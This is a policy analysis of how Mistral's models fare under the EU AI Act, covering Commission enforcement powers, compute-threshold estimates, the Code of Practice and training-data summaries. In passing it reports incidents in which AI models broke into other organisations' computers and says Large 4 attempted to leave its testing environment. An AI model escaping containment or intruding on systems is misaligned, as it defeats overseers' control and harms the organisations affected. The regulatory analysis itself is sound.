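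The Omnibus also gave companies a reason to ask sooner. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. A company that builds a product on Large 4 now needs to know how well the model refuses such requests. The company has a stronger argument for an answer because Article 53 requires Mistral to help downstream providers comply with the Act. Companies that use Large 3 would have to test it themselves or hope that Mistral volunteers the results.

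### The Commission's powers

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Commission a series of increasingly intrusive powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

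If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. For a closed model, this could be the only way for public authorities to examine it independently. Large 4's weights are public, so the Commission could download them and would mainly need Mistral's cooperation to get its test records and training data.

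Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall is much less effective for open-weight models, because it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Checks before release therefore matter far more than a recall for these models, but Article 53 doesn't require providers to show the AI Office anything before release.

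Article 101 covers fines. They can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa. The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A provider can be fined for breaking the Act, giving incorrect or misleading answers, or denying access to its model.

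Downstream providers can help start the process by complaining to the AI Office about a possible infringement. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for them, together with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that asked Mistral about Large 4's limitations and got no answer could use that channel.

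### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

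The requests followed several incidents in which AI models from large laboratories broke into other organisations' computers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests, through an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The article described them as the EU's first step to enforce the Act against model developers.

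In one set of questions, on safety and security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) takes this list from Euractiv's report. The question about theft has little relevance to weights that Mistral lets anyone download, but the questions about outside evaluators cover information that Mistral left out of its announcement of the Large 4 weights.

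The other set was about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Sources disagree on how many companies received each set of requests. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both put the copyright requests alone at more than 30. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her figures add up to roughly the total of more than 30 that Borak attributes to a Commission spokesman, so Mondaq and Nemko Digital probably mistook the total for the number of copyright requests.

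It's also unclear whether companies must answer the requests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies and misleads the Commission. But Mondaq doesn't extend this to developers of general-purpose models, and dpa describes the August requests as binding. Few large developers would want to ignore a request, since that could lead the Commission to evaluate their models itself.

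Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that several providers had already complied by the autumn, but that the Commission wouldn't name them. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to go as far as evaluations, fines and withdrawals, and to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, for example about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

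### Did Mistral receive a request?

It is not publicly known whether Mistral received one of the Commission's information requests. The Commission at first withheld the recipients' names and countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none had replied when it published.

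Borak reports that some of the recipients are in Europe, which makes it somewhat more likely that Mistral was one, since it is the continent's best-known developer of language models. But other European AI companies could have received the copyright questions. Virkkunen also said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them in recent months. The Commission had held technical talks with providers of the most advanced models throughout the previous year. If Mistral took part, the Commission may not have needed to send it a formal request.

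The Commission sends these letters before it decides whether to open an investigation, so a request wouldn't mean that Mistral had broken the law. If Mistral received no request, that wouldn't show that the AI Office had checked its documents and found them adequate. The safety letters could be more informative than the copyright ones, because Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. If Mistral received those questions, the AI Office presumably regards at least one of Mistral's models as posing systemic risk.

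## Do Mistral's largest models count as posing systemic risk?

In the first half of 2026 Mistral classified Large 3 and Medium 3.5 as ordinary general-purpose models. It has not publicly classified Large 4. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral's launch posts don't give the models' training compute. Estimates based on Mistral's disclosures suggest that Large 3 probably stayed below the threshold, while Medium 3.5 and Large 4 may well have crossed it.

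### What the higher class requires

The Act reserves the systemic-risk class for models with high-impact capabilities. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* quotes the definition, under which such capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The worry is that one flaw in such a model could cause harm across the many products that companies build on it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but prefers it for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

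Mistral would have many more obligations if Large 3 counted as posing systemic risk. It would lose the open-source exemption, so it would have to write the documentation for the AI Office and downstream providers that it can otherwise skip because the model has an Apache 2.0 licence. Article 55 of the Act would also require Mistral to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

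The duty to test would change the most, since Article 53 doesn't expressly require any safety tests.

Incident reporting covers serious incidents, which the Act defines by their consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Mistral contained Large 4's attempts to leave its testing environment, so they wouldn't qualify, but they would belong in the assessment of the model's risks.

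### The Safety and Security chapter

The Code of Practice has a chapter on how to meet Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter applies only to companies whose models are among the most advanced available in the EU, for example Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI with o3 and Anthropic with Claude 4 Opus. Mistral signed the Code, but without a systemic-risk model it has no commitments to meet under this chapter.

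A signatory with a systemic-risk model must first write a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its such models. The company must define tiers of risk, explain which level it would accept, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also set out when during development it will test a model, and name the people responsible. The chapter lists four risks every signatory must consider: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The company must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its first systemic-risk model, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

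The Model Report covers a single model and contains the company's test results, reports from outside evaluators, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report first. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after release.

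The public is entitled to much less of this material. Signatories must publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A company could therefore send the AI Office detailed results on nerve agents and publish two pages, or nothing. Downstream providers don't receive the Model Report either.

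The condition ought to be easier to meet for open-weight models, because whoever hosts the model has to apply the safeguards and needs the test results to do so well. But the signatory first decides whether the condition is met, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

The security rules would require little of Mistral. The chapter requires a company to protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them, which for Large 4 means until 29 October 2026. It also exempts a model that is less capable than another model whose weights are already public. Tom's Hardware reported that at least five Chinese open models scored higher than the Large 4 preview on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several capability tests. Mistral might therefore have been exempt from the security rules for Large 4 even before it released the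 weights.

### How Mistral classifies its models

Mistral's legal pages list the models in each family with their type, classification, release date and status. A June 2026 copy of the page covering Large 3 lists both the base version and the finished assistant as "General Purpose AI Model". A May 2026 copy of Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* gives the same classification for Medium 3, its update Medium 3.1, and Medium 3.5. Neither page mentions systemic risk.

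Mistral probably considers these models to be without systemic risk, since one would expect it to record the higher class in a column headed "Classification". The label doesn't rule out systemic risk, though, because every model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose AI model. The classification is Mistral's own judgment. The AI Office doesn't approve such labels, and Mistral gives no compute figure beside them.

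The answer matters most for Large 4, and Cornelißen writes that Mistral's documents don't show how the company classifies it. Mistral stated in July 2026, three months before the Large 4 preview, that it complies with the AI Act. That statement is consistent with classifying Large 4 as posing systemic risk or as not posing it.

The rule for documenting Large 3's training compute is circular. Mistral must record the figure for the AI Office unless the model is exempt, and the model is exempt only if it poses no systemic risk, which depends largely on its training compute. The Commission can resolve this by requesting the figure from Mistral, but outsiders have to estimate it.

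### Estimating the compute from parameters and tokens

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, only the parameters active for a given token count, because the others aren't used to process it.

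The active parameter counts are public for all four models in the table. For Medium 3.5, heise gives a single figure of 128 billion, so the estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Mistral's launch posts don't give the number of training tokens, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the properties of Large 3's training data as "Undisclosed". The third column therefore shows how many tokens each model would have needed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

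Meta reported training Llama 3.1, which it released the day before Large 2, on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. To give a sense of what is plausible, the last two columns show the compute for each Mistral model if Mistral had used as many tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Compute with 15 trillion tokens | Compute with 36 trillion tokens |
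| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large 2 | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 13.0 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 40.7 trillion | 0.4 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Large 4 | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion | 0.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

With the higher count of 52 billion active parameters, Large 4 would need 32.1 trillion tokens.

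Surprisingly, the two models with the fewest total parameters come closest to the threshold. Medium 3.5 is about an eighth the size of Large 4 but uses more than twice as much computation per token. If Mistral trained it on as much text as Meta used in 2024, it crossed the threshold, and "General Purpose AI Model" would be an incomplete description. Mistral may have used less, because developers can get good results from a smaller amount of carefully selected text, and 13 trillion tokens is still a very large amount.

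The same is true of Large 2, but this matters less for now because Mistral has until August 2027 to make its older models comply with the Act.

The training-data summary that every provider must publish is unlikely to settle the question. The highest range for text in the Commission's template is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which could describe a model well below the threshold or one far above it. A lower range would be more useful, because even Medium 3.5 would reach only 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this formula if it were trained on 10 trillion tokens.

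### A second estimate from the hardware

The guidelines also allow providers to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Mistral has disclosed enough about Large 4 to attempt a rough estimate.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell processors, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. The Straits Times' *France's Mistral unveils 'Le Chonk', its latest model in sovereign AI push*, an AFP report, rounds this to 4,000 and says training took two months. Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Running at full speed for 60 days, the 3,800 processors would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations.

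No training run gets near full speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But Large 4 would have crossed the threshold if its chips averaged only about 20% of full speed. At 30%, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta achieved around 40% with the largest Llama 3.1 model. Mixture-of-experts models often achieve less, because their chips have to exchange more data.

The two methods aren't fully consistent. A total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would mean training on about 50 trillion tokens, more than most developers have reported. The chips may have run at a lower share of their top speed than assumed, or Mistral may have spent part of the two months on something other than the main training run. But Mistral may also have used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' top speed and would halve the share needed to cross the threshold. Large 4's training compute was probably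 above 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence doesn't rule out a total somewhat below that.

The hardware used for Large 3 weakly suggests the opposite. Mistral trained the model on 3,000 H200 processors, according to the launch post *Mistral 3*. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 30 to 40% of full speed the cluster would have needed between three and four and a half months to reach the threshold. That is possible, but the time and the 40.7 trillion tokens required make Mistral's classification of Large 3 look reasonable.

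### What the token formula leaves out

The formula covers the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. The Commission also counts much of the other work developers do on a modern model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the work providers must include.

The largest omission for Large 4 is reinforcement learning. ITPro reports that Mistral described the run as "still in flight" when it opened the preview. Mistral continued the run for about three more weeks before publishing the weights. If the same 3,800 chips worked on it throughout at 20% of full speed, those weeks alone would add more than 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral may have used fewer chips, since it was also serving the preview to customers. Still, a model just below the threshold on 6 October could have been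 above it by 29 October.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, usually adds little to the compute total. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to produce a trillion tokens, which is 2% of the threshold. The share grows if the developer generates many versions of each text and keeps only the best.

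Developers often make a small model from a larger one, either by distillation, in which the small model learns from the larger one's output, or by quantisation, which compresses the weights. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider has to count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation or compression, which can add a great deal to the total. It discusses this for the lower threshold, at which a model becomes general-purpose, but the same counting presumably applies to the higher threshold for systemic risk. A small model that Mistral distilled from Large 4 could then fall into the same class as Large 4.

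This may also matter for Medium 3.5. Mistral lists Medium 3 as the base model of the family and Medium 3.5 as a "Model Version". If Mistral built Medium 3.5 by continuing to train Medium 3, the compute of both runs counts. But the entry might equally be a filing category that doesn't indicate how Mistral trained the model.

Counting any of these omitted items would raise the total, so an estimate from the formula is closer to a minimum. A model that sits near the threshold on the formula alone is more likely than not to be above it.

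### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. Developers plan a training run in detail before they pay for it, so Mistral would normally have known long before the preview that Large 4 would cross the threshold.

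Mistral may have notified the Commission without saying so publicly, since the Act doesn't require providers to announce their notifications. Its silence about whether Large 4 is classified as a systemic-risk model is therefore weak evidence either way. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, where outsiders could in principle check.

A provider can also contest the presumption. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers*, the provider can submit evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or show that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. It can send these arguments with the notification.

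Mistral would have a decent case on capabilities. The threshold is a fixed number, while the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones available, which improve every few months. A training run of a size that was exceptional in 2024 can therefore produce a fairly ordinary model in 2026. The Large 4 preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best of the Chinese open models that Tom's Hardware compares with it. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* quotes Mistral's claim that Large 4 is "closing the gap with frontier models", which implies that a gap remains.

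Cybersecurity is the difficult part of that case. Mistral advertised the preview's 82% on CyberGym-E2E as the highest score of any model. That comparison overstates Large 4's relative ability, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% after declining some of the tasks. On the two other tests in the same cyber index, Large 4 scored 51% and 16%, well behind Astra's 63% and 37%. Mistral could use those results to argue that Large 4 isn't among the most capable models at hacking. The Commission could reply that a slightly weaker model that will find and reproduce a flaw is more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses, especially when anybody can download the weaker one.

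The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Paul, Weiss lists the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the types of input and output among the criteria. The full list, in Annex XIII of the Act, also includes a model's reach in the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Mistral sells mainly to businesses, so its models could plausibly meet that criterion.

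Some of the Act's reasoning about systemic risk fits Large 4. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that the risk can depend on how a provider releases a model, whether users can remove its safeguards, what tools it can access, and how well it can find and exploit software flaws. Large 4's weights are public, its safeguards are removable, and Mistral has acknowledged that the model could help with real attacks. These facts don't oblige the Commission to classify Large 4 as posing systemic risk, but they mean it could do so even if the model's compute figure were 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

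Designation is harder to undo than the presumption. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. Designating Large 4 would also come too late to affect the copies people have already downloaded.

### The Seoul commitments

Before any of these duties applied, Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced by the British and South Korean governments, lists Mistral AI among the sixteen companies that agreed to the voluntary commitments at the summit in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

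Each company agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and the steps the company would take to stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised to release the details before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

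Most of the other signatories kept the promise, at least formally. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 the list had entries for ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Cohere of Canada, none of which is usually counted among the leading laboratories.

There's no public sign that Mistral did the same by the deadline or in the year and a half that followed. It got no point for risk thresholds in Stanford's 2025 index and an F for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. The F alone could mean that Mistral had a very poor framework, but together with Stanford's result it suggests that Mistral had published no thresholds.

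Mistral may not have broken any law. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for ignoring them. The AI Act, through the Code, calls for a Framework only from providers of systemic-risk models, and Mistral classifies neither Large 3 nor Medium 3.5 as one. If Mistral has notified the Commission about Large 4, it may already have given the AI Office a Framework without publishing it.

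But the promise Mistral made in Seoul in 2024 had its own deadline and no compute threshold, and on the public evidence Mistral didn't keep it. Its best defence is that the commitments concern "frontier" models and that its own were never quite at the frontier. This is harder to accept because Mistral signed as a developer of such models, and because Naver and Cohere didn't use the same reasoning to exempt themselves. Mistral could also have published a short framework explaining which capabilities it would consider dangerous and why its models didn't yet have them.

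A framework would have been most useful in October 2026, when Mistral found that Large 4 might help people carry out real attacks and still released the weights. Readers could have compared that finding with a limit Mistral had set in advance.

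## What has Mistral published since it signed the Code, and did signing cause it?

Since it committed to the Code of Practice in July 2025, Mistral has published summaries of the training data for at least five models and technical documentation for at least one of them. It has published very little about hazard tests and, on the public evidence, no safety framework. Every provider has to publish the summaries, whether or not it signed the Code, and Mistral seems to have published its own only when the Commission was about to gain the power to fine companies. Signing probably caused little of what Mistral has published, except possibly the technical documentation.

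### The signature and Mistral's lobbying

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. A day later, OpenAI became the second leading developer to commit to it, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that by 22 July Anthropic had joined them and Meta had refused. Neither report gives Mistral's reasons for signing. The Commission argued for signing by promising signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

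In early July, a week before it committed to the Code, Mistral was one of more than 40 large European companies that called on the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral. The pause would have included the duties on general-purpose models that were due to start that August.

Joel Kaplan of Meta cited the same letter on 18 July, when he announced that Meta wouldn't sign the Code. In his statement, which the law firm UGGC Avocats reprints, he argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral had similar complaints about the law but signed the Code. Its position is consistent, since a company can want a law postponed and still prefer clear instructions if it has to comply. But signing the Code is weak evidence that Mistral wanted to disclose more.

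In a white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral AI asks the EU to apply new rules only once the implementing acts, standards and guidelines are available. Under that principle, the duties for general-purpose models might not have started in August 2025, because the Code and the guidelines had come out only weeks earlier and no official European standard existed.

Mistral's more specific requests in the white paper are that the EU clarify the Act's documentation requirements, define the thresholds for systemic risk, replace overlapping reports with common templates, and let companies file through a single portal. These changes would mainly make reporting cheaper. Clearer thresholds would also help outsiders, who currently have to guess whether Large 4 is in the systemic-risk class.

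### The AI Governance Hub

Mistral keeps its compliance documents on its AI Governance Hub, a part of its legal website with separate pages for models including Large 3, the Medium 3 family and Ministral 3 3B. The Large 3 page has a downloadable zip file labelled "Last documentation".

*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, reprints the three-sentence passage on training data from Large 3's technical documentation. Mistral says it trained the model on text and images from the public internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and users' conversations with products such as Le Chat, but it names no dataset and gives no quantities. Open Future compared the passage with similar ones from OpenAI and Google and found that none came close to the detail in the Commission's template for training summaries.

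Neither the hub page nor Open Future's article mentions any safety tests. The data passage also shares a heading with the Code's Model Documentation Form, so Mistral probably based the file on that form, which has no entry for safety test results.

If Large 3 is an ordinary general-purpose model, as Mistral classifies it, the open-source exemption applies and publishing the file still goes beyond what the Act and the Code require.

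### The training summary for Ministral 3 8B

The public summaries contain more information than the three sentences in the technical documentation. The example below is Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Mistral released alongside Large 3. Mistral completed the Commission's template in five pages, and the table follows its order.

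| Field | Mistral's entry | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions covered | Base, Instruct and Reasoning | Whether their training data differed |
| Model it depends on | Mistral Small 3.1, released 17 March 2025 | How Mistral used that model |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Any upper limit |
| Number of images | Between 1 million and 1 billion | Where in that range |
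| Latest data | July 2025 | Dates of the individual datasets |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others described by type | Which editions of Common Crawl, and the names of the others |
| Licensed data | "Other": data access agreements with rights holders | Who the rights holders are |
| Other private data | Synthetic and human-curated datasets | Who supplied them |
| Mistral's own crawling | Yes, up to July 2025 | The crawlers' names and the websites they visited |
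| User data | Yes, from Mistral's other services, unless users opted out | Which services |
| Synthetic data | From Small 3.1, Medium 3, internal models and third parties | How much, and which internal models |
| Removal of illegal content | Filters, deduplication and safety classifiers | How much they removed or missed |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the only dataset that Mistral names. Common Crawl releases dated editions, so readers can't tell from the name alone which pages Mistral used. Mistral describes the other public datasets only by broad type, such as academic, coding, government and legal material.

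The entries on crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their content, have the most obvious gaps. Mistral wrote "NA" in the template's field for its crawlers' names. It also states that its crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, but an owner who wants to exclude only Mistral's crawlers has to know their names.

The template also calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes this as the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected. Mistral instead mentions general-knowledge websites, academic and technical repositories, and government or legal sites such as patent portals. A newspaper publisher couldn't tell from this whether Mistral had copied its articles.

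Ministral's dependence on Small 3.1 creates another gap. Mistral released Small 3.1 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary for it. The same deadline applies to Medium 3, which wrote some of the synthetic data. Until Mistral publishes these summaries, the public can't trace what Ministral learned through either model back to its original sources, even if the Ministral summary is correct.

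The entry on illegal content is the only one that bears directly on safety. Mistral writes that it chooses public datasets whose compilers have already excluded illegal and harmful content, and then applies its own filters. It includes robots.txt among the ways of excluding such content, which is odd because the file only lists pages that crawlers should avoid. Mistral doesn't mention child sexual abuse material specifically and gives no figures for what its filters caught.

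### When Mistral published the summary

The summary is dated 31 July 2025 but gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025. Mistral could have drafted it four months in advance, or it might have reused a form it first filled in that July, since the Commission had just released the template (Mishcon de Reya, *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, 2025).

A mistyped year is more likely. AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), its record for a sister model, dates the last update to 31 July 2026. That date fits the other evidence. Open Future found no proper summary a week after the models' release. In January 2026, Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* still listed Mistral among the companies that hadn't published one. More than six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and Pandit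 (2026) reported that none of the major providers had complied.

If the year is 2026, Mistral completed the summary two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began and about eight months after it was due. Génération-NT reports that the companies officially blamed technical complexity and difficulty tracing all their sources. That is a poor excuse for Mistral's delay, because its summary names one dataset and describes the rest in general terms. Open Future suspected that developers were buying time, each waiting for another to publish the first complete summary.

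### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *Methodology* divides each summary into eight parts and applies 242 questions, such as whether it has a date and whether the date is accurate. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, and the final score is the weighted total as a percentage of the highest possible total.

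The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension. A score of at least 50% but below 60% earns a C, which the Lab labels "Marginal". The researchers weighted each piece of information by how important they thought it was. An accurate date has a weight of only 1, so a wrong year would barely lower Mistral's score.

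Ministral 3 3B scored 57.93% for transparency and 58.93% for usefulness, a C for both. It did worst on crawled data, with about 40% on each measure, and got zero for the usefulness of its section on synthetic data. The Lab criticised the missing list of websites, the incomplete list of public datasets, and descriptions with less detail than the template requires.

The Lab gave the section on data processing 100% for transparency, although it contains the vague entry on illegal content. The Lab assumes an entry is correct unless something else in the document contradicts it. A full score therefore means Mistral completed those fields clearly, but doesn't establish that the filters worked.

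The Lab also remarked that the summaries for the three Ministral models are largely identical. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the 3B model has the same size ranges, dates, parent model and named dataset as the one for the 8B model. Apart from the model's name, the wording differs only in a sentence about images, where one has "the data" and the other has "the dataset". The models may well have shared their training data, in which case a single document would have been enough. But the size ranges are so broad that one model could have been trained on a hundred times as many images as the other and still have the same entry.

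As of early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave all five of Mistral's graded summaries, including those for Large 3 and Small 4, a C for both transparency and usefulness. Mistral is close to the average for transparency and a little above it for usefulness. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) put the typical grades in August at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Much better summaries are possible, since Pleias, another French developer, earned an A+ on both measures.

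The Lab lists two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, among those that need a summary but don't seem to have one. Medium 3.5 and Large 4 aren't on any of its lists. Mistral may have published summaries for them that the Lab hasn't found. The researchers complained in August that they had come across some companies' summaries, including Mistral's, almost by accident.

### What changed after Mistral signed

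Stanford's 2025 transparency index, which covers Medium 3, is the best record of Mistral's earlier disclosure on most subjects. The table compares that record with what Mistral had made public by late 2026.

| Subject | Before signing | By late 2026 | Does the law require Mistral to publish it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | "We do not communicate on our training datasets" | Summaries for at least five models, with types of data, broad size ranges and one named dataset | Yes, for every new general-purpose model |
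| Training compute | No figure for Medium 3 | Number of processors for Large 3 and Large 4, but no FLOP figure | No |
| Information for downstream providers | Model cards, usage guidance and an optional safety prompt | The same kinds of document, plus technical documentation on the hub | No, though it must give some commercial users information |
| Hazard tests | No results for Medium 3 | One refusal rate and an admission of possible uplift for Large 4; none for Large 3 or Small 4 | No |
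| Safety framework | None found | None found | At most a summary, and only if Mistral has a systemic-risk model |

Mistral's disclosures about training data have changed most clearly. Its help site previously contained the flat refusal that Stanford CRFM quoted. By May 2026 Mistral had changed the wording to "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models", and *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets?* still contained that sentence in August. The new wording is closer to Mistral's current practice of describing its datasets in general terms while keeping most of their names and contents secret.

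The new information doesn't reach everyone who uses the models. NVIDIA's page for Large 3 still listed the training data as "Undisclosed" in August 2026, so a developer who relied on that page wouldn't learn that Mistral publishes a summary elsewhere.

For compute, Mistral has disclosed some of its hardware but not how much calculation it did. For a small model, though, the summary provides at least a lower limit. Ministral 3 8B, with eight billion parameters and more than 10 trillion tokens, would have needed at least

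6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold, assuming Mistral counted only the tokens used to train Ministral itself, not those already used for Small 3.1.

Mistral published the refusal rate and the statement about uplift more than 15 months after it signed the Code, and only for the model it markets for cybersecurity work. Customers and journalists would have asked about misuse of such a model even if Mistral hadn't signed. The Code may have played some part if Mistral treats Large 4 as a systemic-risk model, but there's no public evidence that it does.

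### Did signing make the difference?

The duty to publish a training summary applies whether or not a company signs the Code. If signing had a large effect, signatories should have published earlier or better summaries than companies that refused. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it committed to the Code almost as soon as Mistral did, and Meta is useful because it refused. The grades and numbers of summaries in the table come from the AI Accountability Lab.

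| | Mistral | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the Code? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summaries graded by early December 2026 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Transparency grade | C | C+ | C |
| Usefulness grade | C | D+ | D+ |
| Models that seem to lack a required summary | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety framework published before the Code? | None found | Yes | Yes |

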